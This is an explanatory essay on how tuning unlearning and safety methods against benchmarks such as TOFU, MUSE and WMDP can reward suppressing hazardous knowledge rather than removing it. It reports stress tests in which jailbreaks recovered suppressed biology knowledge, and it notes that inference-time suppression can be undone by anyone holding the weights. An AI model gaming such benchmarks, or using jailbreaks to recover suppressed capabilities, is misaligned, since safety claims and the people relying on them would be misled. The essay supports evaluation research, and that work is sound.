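# Goodhart's law when unlearning and safety methods are tuned on their own benchmarks

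## How are unlearning and safety methods scored, and what is tuned?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove specified knowledge or the influence of specified data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. If someone asks a company to delete her records after it has trained a model on them, deleting the files does not change the model. The sure remedy is to retrain without the records. That costs far too much to do on request for a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, so researchers look for cheaper ways to edit the trained model. They have since used the same methods to try to remove copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

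Detoxification and refusal training have similar aims. Detoxification tries to reduce the insulting or hateful text a model writes, and refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. In all of this work, researchers need a score to judge whether a change succeeded, and they often use the same score to choose their methods' settings. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking what people meant it to measure once they use it as a target. How far it applies here depends on which outcomes the scores can distinguish.

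### Suppression and removal

One cook worked for years in a restaurant with a famous sauce and has signed an agreement never to reveal the recipe. Another cook has never seen it. Neither will give the recipe to a customer who asks for it. The customer can tell them apart by asking about allergies instead, or by giving each cook a spoonful of the sauce and a stocked kitchen and timing how long they take to recreate it.

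The first cook is a case of suppression, where the knowledge does not show under the test conditions but someone can still bring it out. Removal is stricter: recovering the knowledge must be no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. The standard is relative because the second cook can learn to make the sauce too, but more slowly than the first.

A stress test tries to recover suppressed knowledge, for example by rephrasing a question, training the model a little further, or storing its numbers at lower precision. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods and metrics, distinguishes benign interventions from the rest. Lowering precision adds no information to a model, so a fact that reappears afterwards was never removed. Further training on the forgotten text does add information, so a fair test is whether the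 model learns the text faster than a model that has never seen it.

The natural standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget data. Over-unlearning means pushing a model below the retrained model's performance on the forget set, usually by damaging it. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer from one such model about an invented novelist's future plans, which starts as an ordinary sentence and ends in "running running running". A model that had never been trained on the novelist would more likely have made something up. Both answers are wrong, so a test that only counts correct answers gives them the same score.

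### Tests with known training data: TOFU and MUSE

Most unlearning tests consist of a forget set, which the model should fail on after unlearning, and a retain set, which it should still handle well. Researchers use each term to mean either training text or test questions.

In TOFU the two are nearly the same. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned existing models (trained them briefly again) on the 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are invented, the models can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Building a reference model takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors.

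The score rests on a "truth ratio", which the benchmark computes for each forget question:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that remembers an author gives a low R. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares the spread of R under the unlearned model with the spread under the reference model, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A high value means that the test cannot distinguish the unlearned model from one that never saw the authors. A separate number, model utility, combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. It uses a harmonic mean, so that one collapse drags the whole figure down. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05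 on the smallest forget set, and on the larger sets the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

MUSE applies the same design to real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The question-writing instructions in *MUSE* (2024) require questions that can be answered only with details from the given excerpt, not with common knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026) lists the six properties that MUSE evaluates: memorised knowledge, memorised wording, privacy leakage, preserved utility, scalability, and sustainability under repeated unlearning requests.

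### Hazard questions, toxicity ratings and refusals

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests a model's knowledge of dangerous topics. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is the letter from A to D that it rates most probable. To avoid publishing the dangerous knowledge itself, the question writers asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. The main test of what the model should keep is MMLU, a general exam in the same format.

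A good unlearning result on WMDP is a large drop in accuracy on its questions with little loss on MMLU. When Li and colleagues applied their own method, RMU, to the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B, its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

WMDP has no reference model retrained without the hazardous material. Its forget text consists of biology papers used to write the questions, and code and documentation from GitHub. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that nobody fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on that text, so the knowledge must come from the model's general training. Building a reference model would mean finding and removing every relevant passage in that training data, then retraining from scratch. In practice, the 25% expected from random guessing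 serves as a rough substitute. A model that had read nothing hazardous might well score higher, because ordinary biology is enough to rule out some options.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. Some evidence supports WMDP's construct validity. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them was close to its accuracy on the public questions both before and after RMU. The public questions therefore seem to be a fair proxy for more dangerous questions of the same form. This result doesn't establish whether prompts in a different form would elicit the knowledge, and Li and colleagues warn that four-option questions may miss hazards that only appear in longer, end-to-end tasks.

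Detoxification needs a different score because it concerns the text a model generates more than the knowledge it stores. In a typical test, the model continues a batch of opening phrases, and a toxicity classifier scores each continuation for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Researchers then report the average score or the share of texts above some cutoff, so any systematic error in the classifier also biases the result.

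Researchers score refusal by giving the model a list of harmful requests and counting the share it declines. One such list is AdvBench, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes as a benchmark of harmful instructions. Researchers may identify refusals simply by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", or they may have a second model judge each reply. A model that declines everything gets a perfect score, so a careful evaluation also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

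### The numbers in an unlearning loss

Most methods that edit a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, work by minimising a loss, a formula whose value falls as the model comes closer to what the researcher wants. For unlearning the usual form is

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget training text. The retain term rises as the model gets worse, or just changes, on the retain training text. The coefficient α weights the retain term against the forget term. If α is small, the model loses a lot besides the target, and if α is very large, the model hardly changes. In gradient difference, one of the TOFU baselines, the forget term is the negative of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget text, and α is 1.

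RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, acts on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers while it reads. Its loss, averaged over the words of the text, is

$$L = \lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{retain}}) - M_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

M stands for the activations at a chosen layer ℓ, in both the edited model and the original, and u is a fixed random direction. The forget term moves the activations on hazardous text to a distance c along u. Li and colleagues suggest that activations this large are hard for the later layers to process. The retain term keeps the activations on harmless text near their values in the original model.

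Nothing in the formula supplies ℓ, c or α, or the number of training steps and the learning rate. These are hyperparameters, settings that the researcher chooses and that the model does not learn in training. Li and colleagues searched over layers from the third to the last, tried 150, 300 and 500 training steps, tuned α, and settled on these values:

| Model | Layer ℓ | Distance c | Retain weight α |
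|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 |

The distance c for Zephyr-7B is about 46 times smaller than for the other two models, so anyone with a new model probably has to search for its value again. Researchers also choose the retain text. Li and colleagues collected general biology papers and ordinary programming text, but switched to Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after finding that RMU did better with it. In later work on WMDP, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses Wikitext, while *Forget What Comes Next* uses the subject-specific text.

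Tuning quickly produces many candidate models. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) audits 398 unlearned models that the OpenUnlearning project had released for a single TOFU task. They come from eight methods, or about 50 models per method. A selection rule is the stated procedure for picking one configuration, or one checkpoint saved during training, from the candidates. Machine-learning researchers ordinarily use a validation set to make this choice and a test set to report the result once. They keep the two separate because the best of many noisy scores overstates the winner's true quality (the winner's curse), so the winner needs a fresh measurement.

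### How a benchmark shapes a method

The most direct way to tune on a benchmark is to train on its test items. Li and colleagues rule this out for WMDP. They want methods that unlearn a whole field from limited samples, so a method should not assume access to the questions. Neither term of the RMU loss uses them. *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks by Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), found other papers that claim success on the same questions they used for training.

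A researcher can tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions. For example, she might run RMU with 30 combinations of ℓ, c and α, measure the WMDP and MMLU accuracy of each, and keep the best. The questions then influence the model through her choice of settings. If two settings give the same low WMDP accuracy, one because the knowledge is gone and the other because the model handles that style of question badly, she can't tell them apart by their scores. This kind of tuning is routine enough that *UnlearningSoup* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether repeated tuning is necessary.

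Selection also happens across the field over years, as researchers publish, cite and build on the methods that score well and drop the others. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* supports its method by reporting lower hazard accuracy on WMDP than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares methods by their TOFU scores. Both practices are legitimate, because methods can't be compared without common tests. But if a score favours suppression, the field will accumulate suppression methods even when every author has tuned honestly. The review *SoK* (2025) warns that relying on one benchmark may produce models optimised for test performance instead of real-world forgetting.

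Banning training on test questions doesn't stop researchers from tuning their methods on a benchmark, or the field from favoring methods that score well on it. Both pressures are stronger when many researchers use the same few tests. Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public repository, Awesome LLM Unlearning, and found that 82% evaluated with forget and retain sets of test questions. Almost half used one of the same five benchmarks, and those papers drew about 80% of the sample's citations. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the 72 papers. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the repository reflects its curators' tastes, so these figures are only indicative of the field as a whole.

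Newer evidence is consistent with this, though it doesn't include comparable percentages. A table in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists 31 papers that use TOFU, 17 that use WMDP, 10 that use MUSE, 9 that use a Harry Potter test, and at most a handful that use any other benchmark. Seven papers are listed under both TOFU and WMDP, so 41 used at least one of them. *K-Bench* still describes TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as dominating unlearning evaluation.

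Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, warned that benchmarking on it alone may give "a false sense of model safety". Thaker and colleagues quote that warning and cite four papers that evaluate unlearning only on WMDP.

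## Why would picking the best score favour suppression?

A researcher can keep the test questions out of training and still choose a model that hides the knowledge she wanted to remove. The argument that this will tend to happen has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A benchmark score depends on only some of the outputs a model can produce.
2. Removing knowledge, suppressing it and damaging the model can all lower the score by the same amount.
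3. Suppression costs less than removal, either in retained ability or in effort.
4. The researcher chooses between candidates by their score and their measured cost, and by nothing else.
5. So the model she chooses will tend to be one that suppresses.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that once failing to answer becomes the standard sign of forgetting, methods built to block answers are "structurally advantaged". They describe a feedback loop in which "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable blocking of the benchmark's own prompts.

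### How well the premises hold

Premise 1, that a score depends on only some outputs, is true of any test, so the amount the score leaves out is what matters. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU in which the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the reply's overlap with the correct wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both drops look like successful forgetting, but the reply still contained private content, including the key word "English".

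A score based on outputs can also miss knowledge that remains inside the model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* tests for this with an audit called J-Access, which uses questions that point to a forgotten TOFU author without giving the name. The audit keeps only the questions the model fails to answer with that name. It then translates the activations in the model's middle and later layers into words, and checks whether any part of the name is among the ten highest-ranked. By this measure, 85% of the 398 unlearned models kept more access to the forgotten authors than a model that had never seen them. The share was 100% for two of the eight methods but only 46% for NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), which trains a model away from the forget answers while trying to avoid the collapse that cruder methods cause. Some of the candidate models therefore probably do more than suppress the knowledge.

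The best evidence for premise 2, that different changes can produce the same score, comes from *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026), which tested five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. The model scored 69% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. RMU lowered this to 25.0% and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, to 26.1%. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's defences, then raised the SimNPO model's score to 60% but the RMU model's to only 28%.

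SimNPO had therefore mostly suppressed the knowledge. RMU more likely damaged the model severely than removed the knowledge. The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, and its accuracy on 100 harmless biology questions about neighbouring topics fell from 100% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Diamant and colleagues generated these questions with a language model, and no human expert checked them. The two methods failed in different ways despite having nearly equal scores.

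Premise 3, that suppression is easier, is the least secure. It's simple to defend if "easier" means less effort. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU fell by less than one point. RMU, which does change the weights, did no better on either benchmark. Calibrating the redirection for a new model requires a search over layers and strengths, with one evaluation per pair. Nothing has been removed, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the redirection and get the original back.

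Removing dangerous biology should also reduce the ability a model is meant to retain, because it overlaps with ordinary biology. But MMLU has few questions on the neighbouring topics and would show little of that loss. When Diamant and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, the model lost about one point on MMLU and 51 points on harmless questions about neighbouring topics. A method that truly removed the knowledge could have the same side effect and still lose little on MMLU. In TOFU, researchers can retrain without the forget data, and the retrained model keeps everything it should, with extra computing as the only drawback. WMDP has no such reference model for Zephyr-7B, so a researcher who tunes on it can't check directly how much other ability removal would take away.

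Picking the best score can favour suppression even if removal is no harder, simply because more of the candidate models suppress. Suppose 45 of a researcher's 48 candidates suppress knowledge and three remove it, and the two groups score equally well on average. She will probably still choose a suppressing model, because most of the models near the top will be suppressing ones.

Premise 4, that the researcher looks only at the score and measured side effects, describes a common selection rule. Even Diamant and colleagues, who were building harder tests, chose their hyperparameters for the sharpest fall in WMDP accuracy with the least loss on MMLU. If a researcher adds a stress test to her rule, the test becomes part of the score and the same argument applies to it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* tried a strong version of this by training models to lower their J-Access scores directly. The scores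 fell, but later fine-tuning brought back more of the forgotten knowledge than before. Training against a score applies much more pressure than choosing among finished models, so selection alone might do less harm.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model starts with 64% accuracy on a set of hazard questions. A researcher ranks three candidates by forget score minus retain loss. The forget score is the drop in hazard accuracy, and the retain loss is the drop in MMLU accuracy, both in percentage points.

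| Candidate | Hazard accuracy | Forget score | Retain loss | Ranking score | Hazard accuracy under a stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | 27% | 37 | 1 | 36 | 58% |
| Removing | 31% | 33 | 4 | 29 | 34% |
| Damaged | 25% | 39 | 20 | 19 | 26% |

The removing candidate can still use ordinary biology to rule out some wrong options. That makes its forget score four points worse, and its overall score is seven points lower than the suppressing candidate's. The researcher can't fix this by changing the weight on retained ability, because the suppressing candidate scores better on both forgetting and retained ability.

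She doesn't see the last column. If she measured the forget score under the stress test, the suppressing candidate would get 64 − 58 − 1 = 5 and the removing candidate would get 64 − 34 − 4 = 26.

These numbers depend on premise 3 being true. If the removing candidate had also reached 27% and lost nothing on MMLU, it would have won with 37. So the example shows how the ranking can go wrong, but not how often it does.

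The same subtraction can be applied to Diamant and colleagues' results for real models. For biology, OrthoGrad scores highest of the five methods on Llama-3-8B and ELM scores highest on Zephyr-7B, and in both cases jailbreaks recovered the most hazardous knowledge from the top-scoring model. However, ELM's lead over RMU on Zephyr-7B is only 0.2 points, well within chance. For cybersecurity, ELM scores highest on Llama-3-8B and RMU on Zephyr-7B, and these were the second-hardest and the hardest of the five to recover knowledge from, respectively. Four rankings are too few to establish how often the best score goes to the model with the most recoverable knowledge, but they fit a tendency better than a rule that it always does.

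### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal behind it. For unlearning, the measure is the benchmark score, and the goal is to remove the target knowledge and leave everything else intact.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus some random error. Picking the highest measurement also means picking a large error, so the goal is usually lower than the measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The harm depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error has only a weak effect. If extreme errors are common enough, however, the candidates with the very best scores can be worse than those just below them. The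 error from asking a limited number of multiple-choice questions is close to normal, so by itself it should leave the chosen model only slightly worse than it looks.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimising a measure hard pushes it into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. An unedited language model that scores 25% on WMDP biology probably knows little biology. That needn't be true of a model edited down from 64% to 25%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change in behaviour can be sharp. Aggressive unlearning settings carry the most risk of it because they move a model furthest from its original state.

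The causal variant, in which someone changes the measure without changing the goal, fits suppression best. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters her students' grades without improving their learning. An unlearning method does the same if it makes a model fail four-option questions but leaves its knowledge of biology in place. This can happen without random error or extreme values.

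Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants, while causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Unlearning involves both intervention and selection, because training intervenes on the model and can produce candidates that suppress knowledge, and the hyperparameter search then selects among them.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, which a researcher tuning RMU on Zephyr-7B doesn't face. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies heavy optimization of a learned score, sets the adversarial variant aside because its models weren't capable enough for adversarial strategies, but warns that future systems might be.

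People can be the agent too. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. If conferences reward low WMDP scores, researchers have a reason to produce them. This can shift the field even if researchers sincerely believe that the scores measure removal.

### Two kinds of overstatement

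A chosen model's score can overstate its quality for two reasons, and it helps to write them separately. Let *s* be the model's accuracy on the benchmark's hazard questions, *p* its accuracy on an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind, and *k* its accuracy when someone makes a serious effort to bring the knowledge out. Then

$$k - s = (p - s) + (k - p)$$

The term *p* − *s* is luck in which questions the test includes. It averages zero for a model chosen in advance, but it is positive on average for the best of many, because the researcher has picked a low *s*. This is the winner's curse. The term *k* − *p* is a failure of construct validity, because the test doesn't measure all the knowledge someone could recover.

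The size of the luck is easy to estimate. For a model with a true accuracy of 25%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1273}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. Now suppose that a researcher tries four layers, four distances and three retain weights, which makes 48 configurations. Suppose also that all 48 have a true accuracy of exactly 25%, and that their errors are independent. The lowest of 48 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.23 standard errors below the mean, and 2.23 × 1.21 is about 2.7 points. She would report roughly 22.3% for a model that is no better than the other 47.

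The real figure should be smaller, because all the configurations answer the same questions. Questions that happen to be hard for this kind of model lower every score together, which doesn't help any one configuration win. When each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 2.7 points to 1.9. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) makes the general point. Real differences between configurations reduce the gain from luck further, because the winner then wins partly on merit.

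Looking at each test result before designing the next model can also increase this error. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on estimating such error, contrasts a researcher who works this way with one who designs all her models first and tests them together. The researcher who sees each result can gradually fit her designs to the quirks of the test questions. For this reason, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

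More questions would reduce the effect of luck. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many would halve the 2.7 points, and 10,000 would reduce them to about 1. With only the 408 chemistry questions, luck could account for almost 5 points.

Adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce *k* − *p*. In the worked example, the suppressing candidate scored 27%, but a stress test recovered 58%, a gap of 31 points. With a hundred times as many four-option questions, the researcher would measure the 27% very precisely, but the gap would still be 31 points. A fresh set of such questions would not reduce it either.

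Whether *k* − *p* counts as an error depends on what the researcher claims. Yoon and colleagues argue that WMDP measures suppression of a capability and that researchers should describe it that way. A company that only wants its chatbot to stop answering ordinary questions about pathogens might be satisfied with suppression. The gap matters when someone claims that the capability has been removed, or when users can fine-tune or jailbreak the model.

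### Evidence from reused test sets

The obvious objection is that machine-learning researchers have tuned on the same test sets for years without much harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that had been studied intensely for almost a decade. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

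The details suggest that overuse of the old ImageNet test did not cause this drop. The models ranked almost the same on both tests, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

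*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) made a cleaner comparison using 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on one part of a test set during the contest and their scores on a hidden part decide the winner. The most popular competitions drew up to 35,000 submissions. Even among the top entries, the public score typically exceeded the hidden one by less than a point, if at all. Most exceptions had very small test sets or different kinds of data in the public and hidden parts. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harmful effect of this sort in about 60% of the hyperparameter searches it examined.

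This is good evidence that *p* − *s* is usually small. It's a bit less reassuring for WMDP than for ImageNet, because Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples and WMDP has 1,273 biology questions. Still, gaining a couple of points by luck wouldn't change anyone's view of an unlearning method.

It isn't evidence about *k* − *p*. Kaggle usually divides each test set at random, so the public and hidden parts test the same thing in the same way. Roelofs and colleagues define overfitting within a single source of data and explicitly exclude drops that occur when the data change. In their conclusion, they suggest that such changes may be a more pressing problem than reused test sets. A Kaggle-style study of WMDP would hide half of the multiple-choice questions and score every model on them. A model that had merely become bad at multiple-choice questions would do equally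 badly on both halves, so the study would find no overfitting.

Recht and colleagues found that ImageNet rankings held when the images were changed slightly, but this tells us little about unlearning benchmarks, which reward low scores on the forget set. A high score on ImageNet is strong evidence of ability, because it's very hard to label thousands of varied photographs correctly without recognising what is in them. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, since a model can get questions wrong for many reasons.

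### Damage instead of suppression

Another objection is that selection does go wrong, but not necessarily by favouring suppression. The first two premises don't single out suppression, and a researcher who rewards low accuracy might end up with a broken model instead. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget text badly, brings WMDP accuracy close to guessing but also removes a large part of the model's MMLU accuracy.

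The outcome can depend on the model as well as the method. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether a model still holds associations with a person or thing by asking questions that don't name it. After three common methods were applied to Qwen3-8B, it still answered 58% to 69% of these indirect questions correctly, which means much of the knowledge had survived. On Llama-3-8B, the same methods brought accuracy down to between 35% and 40%. But accuracy on a sanity check also fell, from 100% to between 36% and 52%. *ShadowBench* attributes the forgetting to catastrophic damage to the weights.

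The retain score is supposed to prevent this, and it mostly does when the damage is general. In the worked example, the damaged candidate would win only if the researcher gave retained ability about a tenth of the weight she gave forgetting. Damage confined to topics the retain test barely covers is harder to catch, as the 51-point loss on harmless biology questions shows.

Selecting for low scores on the forget questions can directly reward damage if some of those questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated 128 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. The study's model, Gemma 2 9B, began at 58% accuracy. If it forgot everything dangerous and nothing else, it would guess on 108 questions, keep its old accuracy on the other 20, and score about 30% overall. Choosing a model that scores 25% over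 one that scores 30% would then favour a model that had lost harmless knowledge too.

Choosing by forget score and retain loss favours any change that lowers accuracy on the forget questions without affecting performance on the retain questions. Suppression fits that description well, and so does damage to anything the retain questions don't cover. Removal can fit it too, but the score gives a researcher no particular reason to expect removal.

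## How are unlearning hyperparameters chosen, and may the test set be used?

Unlearning researchers have no agreed procedure for choosing hyperparameters. Some pick the configuration with the best benchmark score, and others use one configuration for every method they compare. Picking by benchmark score usually means tuning on the test set, which machine-learning courses teach students never to do. But there is a serious argument that unlearning is an exception, at least when the test covers exactly what the model should forget.

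### Selection rules in published papers

Diamant and colleagues' rule was to choose the settings that gave the sharpest fall in WMDP accuracy with the least loss on MMLU. They applied it to only five of their ten combinations of method and base model, which they tuned themselves within ranges from the methods' original papers. For RMU on Llama-3-8B, for example, they varied α and tried two learning rates and seven values of the distance c, from 5 to 1,000. For the other five combinations, including both ELM models and the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, they downloaded weights released by the methods' inventors, so those models reflect whatever rule the inventors used.

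Their rule doesn't specify how much MMLU accuracy a fall in WMDP accuracy is worth. For cybersecurity on Llama-3-8B, they chose an RMU model whose WMDP accuracy fell from 44% to 27%, but whose MMLU accuracy fell from 60% to 23%, which is below chance. If a point of MMLU counted as much as a point of WMDP, the original model would have scored much better than this one. We can't tell from "least loss" whether every other setting in the search was worse or the rule gave MMLU little weight.

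Li and colleagues may have chosen RMU's settings in the same way. An early version of their paper, which describes a related method called CUT, charts the results of a hyperparameter search by WMDP and MMLU accuracy, so they did measure candidate configurations on the benchmark while developing their methods. But neither the chart nor the ranges they searched establish that they picked RMU's published settings by those scores.

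*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classified eight earlier unlearning benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Five used the same hyperparameters for every method, two tuned each method separately, and one didn't list its settings. The count may be slightly off, because the paper's text cites PEBench, one of the two separately tuned benchmarks, as an example of shared settings. Where a benchmark's paper didn't describe how its authors chose the settings, Chew and colleagues worked from the released code. The count therefore shows how often researchers tuned each method separately, but not how many stated the rule they used.

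Chew and colleagues choose the configuration that maximizes the average score on retained material minus the average score on forgotten material. They compute both averages on training examples, so the test examples do not influence the choice.

### The case for tuning on the forget set

In most of machine learning, researchers keep the test set out of tuning so that they can measure how the model performs on data it hasn't seen. Dorna and colleagues argue that unlearning on TOFU or MUSE has a different purpose, because the forget set is the exact material that the model should lose. A developer who has to erase it can try a setting, check what the model still retains, and try again until nothing is left. Dorna and colleagues consider this permissible and describe it as a way to make sure that forgetting is thorough before deployment.

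A developer can reasonably check an unlearning method against the forget set as often as she likes, because those are the only examples she has to erase. In the TOFU task that Dorna and colleagues use, the forget set is 400 question-and-answer pairs. A developer would also have the forget set for every real deletion request, so an experiment that forbade her to look at it would be less realistic than one that let her.

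Dorna and colleagues advise against tuning on what they call "oracle" metrics, because a developer won't have the resources these metrics require. Some compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget data. Others need a set of texts that resemble the forget set in every way except that the model never trained on them. The point about retrained models is hard to dispute, since a developer who had such a model could release it and skip unlearning.

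This seems right for the facts on the list, but a model can fail on one wording of a question and still answer another. A developer who tests 400 questions has therefore checked only those 400 prompts, not every way of asking for the same facts. TOFU's own evaluation reuses the questions from training. Dorna and colleagues worry that this inflates the scores, so they use paraphrased questions in their comparison.

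The argument doesn't justify tuning on the retain questions either. The model has to keep everything outside the forget set, and no benchmark can list all of that. TOFU's questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts are only a sample. A developer who picks the setting that does best on that sample is tuning on a test set in the ordinary, objectionable sense. Chew and colleagues make a related complaint about MMUBench and PEBench, which separate training from test examples in the forget set but not in the retain set.

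Whether a researcher may tune a method on the data she tests it on also depends on what she claims. If she claims that the method works well when tuned afresh for each deletion request, tuning on the forget set is part of what she is testing. If she recommends particular settings for other people's models and data, she has to test those settings on data she didn't use to choose them.

### Why the argument does not extend to WMDP

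WMDP's 1,273 biology questions are a sample from a much larger body of hazardous knowledge, and the goal of unlearning is to remove that knowledge rather than just the answers to those questions. If a model answers all of them incorrectly but can still help someone make a pathogen more transmissible, unlearning has failed. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their aim with unlearning for copyright or privacy.

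Unlearning for WMDP aims to remove all of a model's hazardous knowledge in a subject such as biology, but the benchmark tests only a sample of it, with 1,273 biology questions. If developers keep adjusting hyperparameters until the model does poorly on those questions, their score is weak evidence that the model has lost the rest of that knowledge. This is true even if they never train on the questions themselves.

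Chew and colleagues similarly distinguish forgetting particular items from forgetting a concept. A credit card number is one exact string, so testing a model on that string may be adequate. Tokyo Tower can appear from any angle and in any weather, so a model that no longer recognises it in the photographs used for unlearning may still recognise it in a new one. In one of their examples, accuracy on forgotten concepts was well below its original level for the photographs used in unlearning but noticeably higher for unseen photographs of the same things. In their comparison, this gap was larger for questions with images than for text-only questions.

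TOFU's facts about invented authors fall between the card number and the tower because each fact is specific but can be worded in many ways. Hazardous biology is closer to the tower, and its facts are also connected, so a model might derive a forgotten answer from others it retains.

The objection to oracle metrics, that they need a retrained model a developer wouldn't have, also has little force for WMDP, because no researcher has such a model. Researchers could, however, choose hyperparameters on one half of WMDP's questions and test on the other. Li and colleagues split the questions this way for one experiment, training simple classifiers on a model's activations with one half and scoring them on the other. Such a split would deal with the winner's curse, though both halves would still consist of four-option questions.

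### What OpenUnlearning's tuning target rewards

Even where tuning on the forget set is legitimate, a researcher still has to decide what score to aim for. The comparison of eight methods in OpenUnlearning shows how much this matters. Dorna and colleagues ran it on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They report 27 tuning trials per method, although the settings they list make between 20 and 27 combinations. They kept the configuration with the highest harmonic mean of two scores:

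$$H = \frac{2mu}{m + u}$$

The memorisation score *m* combines four measures of how well a model predicts the true answers about the forgotten authors. Despite its name, a higher *m* means the model remembers less. The utility score *u* combines TOFU's model utility with a check that answers about the forgotten authors aren't gibberish. For the model before unlearning, *u* equals 1.

For their main ranking, Dorna and colleagues add a privacy score based on membership inference attacks, which are attempts to infer whether a model was trained on a given text. The score is higher when the attack results are closer to those for the retrained model.

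Among the eight methods, AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers, while IdkDPO and IdkNLL train it to say "I don't know". UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions, adjusted to make the true words less likely. GradDiff (gradient difference) is one of the TOFU baselines.

| Model | *m* | *u* | Privacy | Mean of *m* and *u* | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
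| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
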